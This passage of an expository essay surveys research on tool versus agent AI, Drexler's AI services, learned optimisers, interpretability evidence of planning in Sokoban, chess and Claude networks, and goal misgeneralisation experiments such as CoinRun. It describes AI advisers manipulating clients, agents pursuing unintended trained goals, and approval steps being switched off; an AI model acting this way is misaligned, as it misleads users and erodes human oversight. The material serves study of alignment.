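In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader objected that a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop would have no reason to create an agent that never stops. Another replied that "suggest a plan and stop" limits the tool's actions but not the contents of its plan. Someone would still have to carry out that plan. If the plan openly recommends building an agent, the user faces the same choice as the system administrator who trusts his program enough to let it act. The more worrying case is a plan too complicated for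 the user to see where it leads. This is Yudkowsky's problem of judging what a tool displays.

### Many services instead of one agent

Karnofsky's opponents mostly had in mind a single system that could do everything. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that companies would have little use for one. People value having particular jobs done, such as translating a document or designing a spacecraft, and no single job requires every ability. He expected AI to develop into a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One of the services would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could eventually do any work people wanted. He called this Comprehensive AI Services.

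In Drexler's example of engineering design, one program discusses with the client what to build and writes an informal description, which another program turns into a technical specification. Other programs generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them against the specification, while a library stores useful results for later projects. The client then chooses a design. None of the programs has to pursue an outcome in the wider world, and making each one more efficient would tend to remove any computation unrelated to its task.

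The development of AI could work this way too, with separate programs for inventing training methods, designing chips and running tests, so that progress could be fast without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler also separated learning from use. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving cars can collect data from its whole fleet, train a new version centrally and test it before release. With a thousand cars, it gathers in a day the experience that would take one car a thousand days. Drexler called agency "optional", and his collection of services would include agents only as products for particular jobs.

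He agreed with Gwern that speed would favour AI control in missile defence and financial trading. He thought strategic decisions were different, because they allow more time for thought and mistakes are more serious. If a system can make excellent decisions, it can also suggest excellent options for a leader to choose from. A strategy can include very fast responses even if people took years to decide on it, as with American plans for nuclear war.

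An adviser could still gain control by manipulating the people it advises. Drexler's answer depends on what its developers optimise. Let $V(a)$ be the benefit of following advice $a$, and $q(a)$ the probability that the client follows it. If rejected advice brings no benefit, an adviser that developers optimise for results will select the advice with the highest

$$q(a)\,V(a).$$

Suppose plan A would bring a benefit of 10 but has a 40 per cent chance of acceptance, and plan B would bring 6 with a 90 per cent chance. Multiplying benefit by chance of acceptance gives 4 for A and 5.4 for B, so the adviser recommends B. It could also raise its score by exaggerating A's advantages until the client accepted A. If developers instead optimise for the benefit on the assumption that the client follows the advice, only $V(a)$ counts, so the adviser recommends A and gains nothing by exaggerating.

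Drexler acknowledged that the market might not reward honest advice, since a company that sells advice profits from telling customers what appeals to them. He also warned that AI services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. He saw little practical value in general agents that modify themselves, but he thought people would probably build them unless someone prevented it, because so many dream of doing so.

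### Whether services can stay separate

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed these ideas with Drexler, agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most intellectual jobs well before any single system could outdo people at everything. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are individually harder to make safe, while weak ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

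Ngo doubted that people could divide complex work into parts they understood. While writing his comments on Drexler's view, he had to keep an overall impression of it in mind, revise that impression and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. It is hard to see how one service could understand the view while another wrote the comments. A system could still have parts, but training might have to determine what they did, in which case they would no longer be services with known tasks. People also use much the same mental abilities for most of their work, Ngo argued. If many services needed the same abilities, a single system with those abilities would be more efficient and could also learn new tasks quickly.

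Ngo expected human control to weaken even if Drexler was right about the individual systems. If one AI system sets a company's strategy and another carries it out, and the chief executive can no longer improve on either, the company has no reason to keep paying the executive. The combined system might then be given an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and took it more seriously than other threats.

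Drexler's claim that a leader can always choose from a menu of options does not fully answer this. A person who can't tell which option is best adds nothing but the delay that Gwern calculates. But companies may keep a chief executive for reasons other than the quality of their decisions, such as having someone shareholders and courts can hold responsible.

### A predictor at the core

Competition might also lead to specialisation within a single product, where a useful agent could still get most of its intelligence from a component that is not an agent. Training a network to predict a fixed collection of text is a very efficient way to turn computation into ability, because the network gets feedback on every token, whereas an agent may work for an hour before it receives one reward. By a rough estimate, 99.9 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version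 of ChatGPT, went into predicting text, and training it to be a helpful chatbot added little.

This is a good objection to Gwern's claim that the most intelligent systems will be those that learn by acting. It is less reassuring about safety, because a small addition can still determine what the whole system does. Text prediction also teaches a network more about agency than one might expect. People write about what they want and what they do to get it, so a network that predicts their writing well must be able to work out what an agent would do next. Gwern reports that the danger of tools acting like agents seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only on prediction, imitated agents.

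In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and several colleagues proposed building a predictor that would avoid this problem. Their "Scientist AI" would have one component that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both would estimate how uncertain their outputs are. Developers would train it to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people. It could help with research. It could also estimate the chance that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, so that software could block the action if the risk was too high. In proposing this second use, Bengio and his colleagues accept that people will build agents anyway. Their proposal also can't prevent anyone from connecting a good predictor to a system that acts on its answers.

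### How a language model becomes an agent

Making that connection takes very little code. An ordinary program runs the following loop:

1. Send the model the goal, a list of the commands it may use and a record of everything so far.
2. Receive the model's text, which includes a proposed command.
3. Run the command.
4. Add the result to the record and return to the first step, unless the model has reported that it is finished or the budget has run out.

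Suppose a shop's website charges customers twice for delivery. The model's first output might be a command to search the code for "delivery". The program runs it, and the results go into the record. The model then proposes opening one of the files, changing a line and running the shop's tests. If a test fails, the error message becomes part of the next input, and the model can propose a different change. The model only produces text, but the model and the loop together make up an agent.

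Karnofsky's distinction depends on the third step, where the program can either show each command to a person and wait for approval or run it immediately. Switching between the two may take a single setting. If a job needs 200 commands and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone has to spend an hour and 40 minutes approving them. The user therefore has a strong reason to turn off approval as soon as the model seems reliable.

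Long jobs require high reliability at each step. If each step has an independent 99 per cent chance of success and any error is fatal, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. In practice, the agent can recover from many errors by reading the error message and trying again, so recovering from mistakes matters as much as avoiding them.

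Developers can train for this directly. They set a model many long tasks with results that a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests, and let it make several attempts at each. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid c_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $c_t$ is the record up to that point and $R$ is the reward for the whole attempt, measured against the average attempt. A single score therefore raises or lowers the probability of every action in the attempt, whether or not that action helped. The model gets practice at dealing with its own mistakes, which recordings of experts rarely show. By this stage its agency is no longer just a matter of the loop around it, because training has shaped the weights themselves for carrying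 tasks through to the end.

### How the predictions have turned out

A short online discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), revisited the dispute a few months after the release of ChatGPT. One participant credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in systems that generate text and images on request, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

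Events since then have mostly supported Gwern's argument. By 2025 the leading AI companies were selling agents that edit software, run it and correct their own errors. The same approach has also spread well beyond programming. SIMA 2 plays video games, and in 2026 people built language-model agents for cosmology research and business databases. These developers already had models that could answer questions, and they chose to do extra work to make them act.

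Some AI systems still work as tools, though. The systems that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad returned proofs for people to mark, which is just what Karnofsky had in mind. A system can also work for a long time without being an agent. AlphaProof could spend days on one problem and still return only a proof. Karnofsky was right that the same intelligence can usually run as either a tool or an agent, but that also makes it easy for anyone to turn a tool into an agent.

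Drexler was also partly right. Companies do build agents as products on top of other AI services, and they still train models centrally and release them in versions. But he expected broad ability to come from combining many specialised systems, whereas developers have put much of it into single models, as Ngo's point about shared abilities would suggest. Drexler's claim about strategy is harder to judge. In jobs like fixing code and updating databases, someone else sets the aim, so the spread of agents there is weak evidence about whether leaders will let agents choose the aims.

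People designed these products to act as agents, and the goal usually comes from the user's instruction. Competition gives companies a reason to let an agent run without approval at every step, but no obvious reason to want one that ignores its customers, since that would be a worse product. Unintended goals would most likely come from training, because developers choose the reward but not what the network learns from it. YouTube's engineers wanted people to keep watching, and the system could learn recommendations that changed viewers' tastes without the engineers intending it.

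## Search and planning learned inside neural networks

Developers can see from the reward how often a network succeeds at a task, but not how it succeeds. A network that finishes long tasks may have learned thousands of rules of thumb for situations like those in its training. It may instead have learned to search, which means considering several actions or plans, estimating where each would lead, and picking the one that does best by some criterion. Training would have produced that criterion without any programmer writing it down, so it is an obvious place to look for a goal that nobody chose.

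### Optimisers that training produces

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines this possibility in detail. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of options, such as plans or policies, for those that score well on a criterion represented inside the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search through options itself, although the person who designed it did.

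Their argument has three steps:

1. A training process, usually gradient descent, searches through possible settings of a network's weights for one that does well on the training objective. This process is the base optimiser.
2. The network it finds may do well because it runs a search of its own while it works. Such a network is a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".)
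3. The network's search needs some criterion for ranking the options. This is its mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion happened to produce good results during training.

If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy it follows, the two searches fit together like this:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right].$$

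The network follows the policy that does best on its mesa-objective, and training selects the weights whose policy does best on the training objective. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through the policy. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions throughout training earn the same score, even if they would lead to different actions in other situations. Their equal scores don't settle which one training is more likely to produce.

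A system's behavioural objective is the outcome its behaviour appears to promote, and an observer can infer it just by watching the system. Everything has one in a trivial sense, including Dennett's lectern. The predictive measure of MacDermott and colleagues applies to behavioural objectives. The mesa-objective is the criterion a system actually uses in its search, so finding it requires looking inside the system. A system can have a clear behavioural objective without any search, like Grace's imaginary robot, which keeps a house tidy by reflex.

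The term "mesa-optimiser" describes a neural network itself, by the kind of algorithm it runs. Hubinger and colleagues warn against picturing a mesa-optimiser as a little agent that forms inside the network.

### When training would favour search

Their main argument for expecting learned search is that it copes well with variety. They measure search in bits, where each bit halves the set of options that remain. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy, and that training has $P$ bits to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of them on a network able to do $x$ bits of search in whatever situation it meets, and divide the rest among the $N$ situations as ready-made responses. Each situation then receives

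$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. Only the ready-made responses are divided by $N$, because the network can direct its whole search at the situation in front of it.

For example, let $P$ be 1,000 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With two kinds of situation, the best choice is one bit of search, which raises the total only from 500 to 500.5. With 40 kinds, the best choice is 20 bits, which raises the total from 25 to 35. The model probably exaggerates the advantage of search, because it assumes that different situations have nothing in common. When situations share features, as in small-board and full-board shogi, one rule of thumb can work for many of them. The researchers call it a toy model with questionable assumptions.

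Search can also be compact. A network that memorises the route through one long maze has to store every turn, whereas a general procedure for solving mazes can be short. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it might produce the general procedure even if the training data contained only one maze.

Whether a network learns to search also depends on how much planning its task requires. A few rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses. In chess and Go, the number of possible continuations grows so quickly that the best programs of 2019 relied on a search written by programmers. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something similar. Training a network to predict people might also lead it to learn search, since it could use the same mechanism to work out their plans and to make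 its own.

Other factors make networks more likely to learn rules of thumb, which researchers call heuristics, instead of search. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it, so it can be more efficient to do the work during training and leave the network with well-tuned responses. This advantage grows when computation per answer is tightly limited and shrinks when the network has a memory that lasts from one step to the next. Gradient descent also improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach an algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Training is less likely to produce search if programmers supply the search themselves or give each system a narrow task, as in Drexler's collection of services.

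Hubinger and colleagues did not say how these considerations balance out. They described the conditions for learned optimisers as very poorly understood and were certain that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous ones. Some later versions of the argument make stronger claims. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on governing groups of AI agents, states that variety, compactness and the need for planning make learned optimisers likely in capable systems. It cites the 2019 paper for this but leaves out the considerations on the other side.

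### The comparison with human evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their argument with biology. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. Plants do so through fixed responses, but human brains can plan, and people plan for food, company, comfort and many other things. These things usually helped our ancestors to reproduce. Today, though, many people decide not to have children and use their ability to plan to carry out that decision. Selection for passing on genes has therefore produced planners whose goals can differ from passing on genes.

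The example proves that this outcome is possible, but it gives little indication of how likely it is in machine learning. Evolution selects DNA, which determines the structure of a brain only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck favours compact designs such as a general ability to search. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it sets every weight directly. It can also correct the same network millions of times, whereas natural selection cannot adjust an individual that is already alive. Quintin Pope, a critic of the analogy, instead compares training with what a person learns in one lifetime. The 2019 paper presents the comparison with evolution only as an evocative analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny.

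The paper also gave no clear example of a learned optimiser in an artificial network. It suggested that they would mostly appear in more advanced systems, and researchers at the time had few ways to tell whether a network contained one. Several groups have since looked inside networks.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, which means they gave it neither a model of how the game responds to moves nor a procedure for planning. The network runs its three layers in sequence three times before each move and keeps its internal state from one move to the next.

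After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of levels it had not seen before, compared with 56 per cent for a network whose design imitates a standard planning method. Forcing the network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level also raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 per cent. A pause should not help a network that relies on fixed reflexes. However, this evidence is all behavioural, and some mechanism other than planning could have produced the same results.

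In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They used probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). For each square of the grid, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The predictions were much more accurate from the activations than from the board alone, and they improved when the agent had extra time before its first move. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that the network uses this information to choose its moves.

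Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short and a long route to the same place, where the agent normally took the short one. While it played, they altered its activations so that the squares on the short route carried the pattern for "never" and the start of the long route carried the pattern for the necessary direction. The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which layer they altered. In levels where the two routes were for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 28 to 34 per cent for the agent's route and 4 to 32 per cent for the box's. The network's representation of its future moves therefore helps determine what it does.

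In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define search as producing several plans, evaluating what each would achieve and selecting the best. Using probes on another network of this design, they could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Altering the represented plan changed a box's direction as intended in about half of cases. The network had also learned to walk in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster while it did so. However, they found no sign that it assigned values to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that it did not search by their definition.

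A year later, an overlapping team traced how the weights construct the plan (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The network stores 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold parts of a route. A high number on a square in a "right" grid means a box or the agent will move right from there. The weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

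The team tested this account by interfering with parts of the network. When they wiped what the 59 route grids had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5 per cent. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the grids at first and only one soon remained, but after the team removed the weights connecting the competing directions, both stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the team made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong.

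Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that an agent containing a learned optimiser now exists. They point out that its internal criterion differs slightly from the reward. In training, each step subtracts 0.1 points from the reward, but the network's numbers along a route don't reflect the route's length. The network tends to choose short routes anyway, because the two ends of a short route meet sooner.

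This is the clearest known case, but whether it satisfies the 2019 definition depends on how explicit the criterion has to be. The network represents competing plans and selects one, but the strength of a route is not an estimate of the reward it would earn. The network is also small, with about 1.3 million weights, and its grids have the same layout as the game. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether an ordinary network in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

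### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a search. The network alone reaches a rating of over 2,600 on the website Lichess. It is therefore close to the case that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, although its training did involve a search.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) tests whether a chess network considers future moves or only recognises promising patterns on the current board. In a typical puzzle from the study, White sacrifices a knight on a square where a pawn has to take it, then gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should affect its choice of the knight move.

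Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which involves running a network on two slightly different inputs and copying some of the activations from one run into the other. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) explains that they adapted Leela, which normally also receives earlier positions, to use only the current one, because this made altered boards easier to construct. To filter out simple pattern recognition, they chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network.

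Replacing the activations on the square of the player's second move made the correct first move much less likely. In the tenth layer, the average effect was equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent, compared with a fall from 50 to 37 per cent for the most influential unrelated square. One of the roughly 1.5 million numbers that control the flow of information between squares links the second move to the first. Setting it to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 18 per cent or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

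Those two results come from interventions, while the third is a correlation. A probe could read the player's move after next from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Together, the three results are good evidence that the network uses a future move to choose the present one. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker network did not, because those seemed most likely to require look-ahead. Their evidence also covers only the correct line of play, and doesn't show that the network compares it with others.

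### Optimisation and planning in language models

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can learn from examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed that some do this by running gradient descent internally. Suppose the input contains pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$, where $y$ is always the same linear function of $x$, followed by a new $x$ for which the network has to predict $y$. One could fit a set of coefficients $w$ by gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. Starting from $w=0$, one step of size $\eta$ gives $w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction is

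$$\hat y=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions. In its simplest form, it computes exactly this kind of sum. It weights the content of each position, here $y_i$, by how well that position matches the current one, here $x_i\cdot x$, and adds the results. One layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can carry out several.

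Von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers trained on such tasks closely matched networks built by hand to take these steps. The evidence is mainly this match rather than an intervention, and it comes from networks trained for the purpose. The network does optimise, since it reduces an error that it computes from its input. But as Taufeeque and colleagues remark, fitting a line to data is not the behaviour of an agent. The error measures the accuracy of a prediction, not any outcome in the world.

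In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found something closer to planning when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, they found activity associated with "rabbit" and "habit", which both fit the rhyme. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

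This intervention was on a model that people were using, and the result is surprising for a system whose basic training is to predict the next token. The model probably learned to plan ahead because a good choice of words early in a line depends on how the line will end, so planning reduces the loss. The plan reaches only a few words ahead, though, and Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of this type apply only to the prompt studied. Their own account of the Sokoban network describes its weights, so it applies to every level.

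### Many small rules

The main alternative to learned search is a large collection of simple heuristics, each useful only in some cases. Arithmetic is a good test because it has a general method that everyone knows. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models answer short sums. They found that the models relied on many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, rather than on the method taught in school or on memorised answers. One neuron might favour answers within a certain range, and another answers with a certain last digit.

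Rules like these can be accurate when combined. For 347 + 285, a rule that favours answers between 625 and 640 and a rule that favours answers ending in 2 leave only 632. Nikankin and colleagues found that switching off the neurons relevant to a sum damaged the model's answer, which showed that the model relies on them. Their finding makes success on new problems weaker evidence that a model has learned a general method. GPT-3 could do many sums that were not in its training data, but a model can do that with overlapping rules of thumb.

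Search and heuristics can also exist in the same network and produce different answers. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, returned to the Leela network and worked out which move it would make if its calculation stopped after each layer. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

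Look-ahead worked normally in these positions. The activations contained the future moves, and interfering with them still affected the probability of the correct move. In 97 per cent of cases, the part of the network that estimates who will win also rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move the network chose. But the correct moves were mostly sacrifices, checks and captures, and in about two thirds of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. When they altered the activations to counteract this bias, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

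Finding a search inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. This weakens the 2019 argument's step from having a mesa-objective to acting on it. Hubinger and colleagues expected a learned optimiser to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations because it works out its actions from that objective. But in Leela, a habit formed in training can override the result of the search.

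### What competence implies about a model of the world

Search requires a model that predicts what actions will do. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain such a model, in the sense that someone could reconstruct it from the agent's choices.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that reveal how likely its actions are to succeed. Take the mouse on ice again, and suppose that it ends up where it aims with probability $p$. Its goal is to succeed either on at most $k$ of its next $n$ attempts or on more than $k$, and it has to commit to one of these at the start. A competent mouse chooses the likelier alternative, so it will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large, switching when $k$ is close to $pn$. If it switches at about 75 when $n$ is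 100, then $p$ must be about 0.75. By repeating this for every situation, action and result, an observer can recover the probability of each result without looking inside the agent.

The agent does not have to be perfect. Suppose its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. One of the two alternatives always has a probability of at least one half, so the agent's choice must have a probability of at least $(1-\delta)/2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of successes differs from $p$ by $\varepsilon$ or more with a probability of at most $p(1-p)/(n\varepsilon^2)$. Combining the two limits the error in the recovered probability to roughly

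$$\varepsilon\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p=0.75$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.065 when $n$ is 100 and 0.0065 when $n$ is 10,000. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate models. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need not contain a world model.

The assumptions are demanding. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and its rules must not change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and do well on every goal of the relevant length, including goals as odd as the one about the mouse. Nobody has shown that a language model meets that standard in a realistic environment.

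Where the theorem applies, it shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses one when it acts, so it leaves open whether the agent searches. In principle, a vast collection of heuristics could make the same choices and would contain the same information. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own, since whoever gives it a task supplies the goal.

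### Planning for a given task

In each study, the network worked towards the outcome that people had trained or asked it to produce. The Sokoban agent was rewarded for pushing boxes onto targets, and it still solved the level when Bush and colleagues forced it to take a longer route. Claude looked ahead to a rhyme because the text so far called for one. The small differences between the Sokoban network's criterion and its reward affect its route but not where it tries to put the boxes. The Sokoban and chess networks receive no instructions, so the experiments could not show whether either would disobey one to pursue its outcome.

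Researchers looking inside a network for a goal of its own would have to identify the criterion it uses to choose actions, then check where that criterion came from and whether it overrides instructions. The methods used on the Sokoban network might be able to identify the criterion in a small system. Nobody has an equally complete account of how a large language model chooses its actions.

A system might also have a goal of its own without any internal search. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search would give a system a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. A large set of heuristics could push steadily towards an outcome that nobody chose. Leela's caution is only a bias in its choice of chess moves, but nobody programmed that bias, and it can determine the move even when the network has already found a forced checkmate.

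## How a trained goal comes to differ from the intended one

Goals that lead to the same actions in training earn the same score, so a system can learn a goal, like Leela's caution, that works in training but fails in new situations.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a small example. An assistant learns to book flights for a woman called Alice by studying her past choices. It gives each flight the score

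$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\,c+\theta_{\text{stops}}\,s+\theta_{\text{night}}\,n,$$

where $c$ is the price, $s$ is the number of stops and $n$ is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The assistant looks for weights that put the flight Alice chose at the top. Alice dislikes expense, night flights and above all stops, so her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night. On one occasion she took a direct night flight at a price of 7. She could have had a night flight with one stop for 4, or a day flight with one stop for 8. Her weights give these three flights −10, −12 and −13. But the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night, give them 9, 1 and 3, so they explain her choice just as well. If Alice later has to choose between a direct day flight for 3 and a direct night flight for 9, an assistant with the wrong weights will book the night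 flight.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a system keeping its skills in a new situation but using them for something other than the intended goal. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not require the system to represent a goal internally. It excludes systems that stop working when conditions change.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles, but it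 generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them, so the raw success rate is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, compared with 55.50 per cent for a script that only ran and jumped to the right at random. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from its skill at staying alive. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that their agent scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so it may have had a slight attraction to coins.

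It is hard to say exactly what goal the network had learned, because two parts of it appear to have learned different things. One part chose the moves, and the other estimated how much reward was still to come, which the training program used to judge those moves. Further experiments indicated that the first part had learned to go right, wherever that led, while the second had learned to value the end of the level. "The agent wanted to reach the end" is a convenient summary, but it leaves out this difference.

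A little variety in training fixed most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent missed it roughly two thirds less often, judging from their graph. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere. A maze game required more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied partly on location until the region was quite large.

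Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of training mazes, and that a perfect mouse scores 1 in every maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores at least $1-\alpha$ on average. Real training stops short of perfection, at some distance $\varepsilon$ from the best possible score, so whenever

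$$\alpha\le\varepsilon$$

it can stop at the corner-seeking mouse. With the cheese elsewhere in one maze out of 100, that mouse averages 0.99 in training. If people then use it where the cheese has moved in nine mazes out of ten, its average could fall to 0.10. The inequality shows that the wrong goal can survive, but not that it will.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training mazes. The adversary looks for mazes where the mouse's score falls furthest below the best possible score, which are the mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. They proved that perfect training of this kind would rule out goal misgeneralisation in any maze the adversary could have chosen. In their experiments, the available methods did better than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The approach also requires that people can create situations that expose the wrong goal,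 and that the reward is correct in those situations.

Armstrong and colleagues at the company Aligned AI instead asked a person to identify the intended goal. Their program explored 50 of the altered CoinRun levels without receiving any reward and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. A person looked at an image illustrating each guess and picked the coin. After further training on that guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels. The method is proprietary and they reported results only for this game, but it illustrates that one answer from a person may be enough to distinguish two goals once someone knows what to ask.

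Sometimes training gives no basis for calling one goal right and another wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the choice came from the network's tendency to learn some features more easily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to pick up a substitute goal when that goal is simpler to learn than the intended one or earns reward more often.

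### Following the wrong guide

The CoinRun agent did not receive its score as input, so it had no way to detect its mistake. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did receive its past rewards. In a simulated three-dimensional world, it had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. It earned a reward for visiting the right sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. During training it often had a partner program that visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner.

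The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it, skilfully avoiding obstacles while its score fell further below zero, and did much worse than an agent moving at random. No one had rewarded it for following, and the reward for visiting spheres was correct throughout. But the partner had never been wrong in training, so the agent never had to learn to stop following it when its score fell.

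Another team had trained this agent for research on imitation. Most known cases, including the altered CoinRun levels, were instead created to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, and Shah and colleagues point out that such demonstrations give little information about how often it happens in practice.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked what 6 was. Every example had included a question, so "ask at least one question, then answer" fitted the examples as well as "ask for what you need".

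### From insecure code to bad advice

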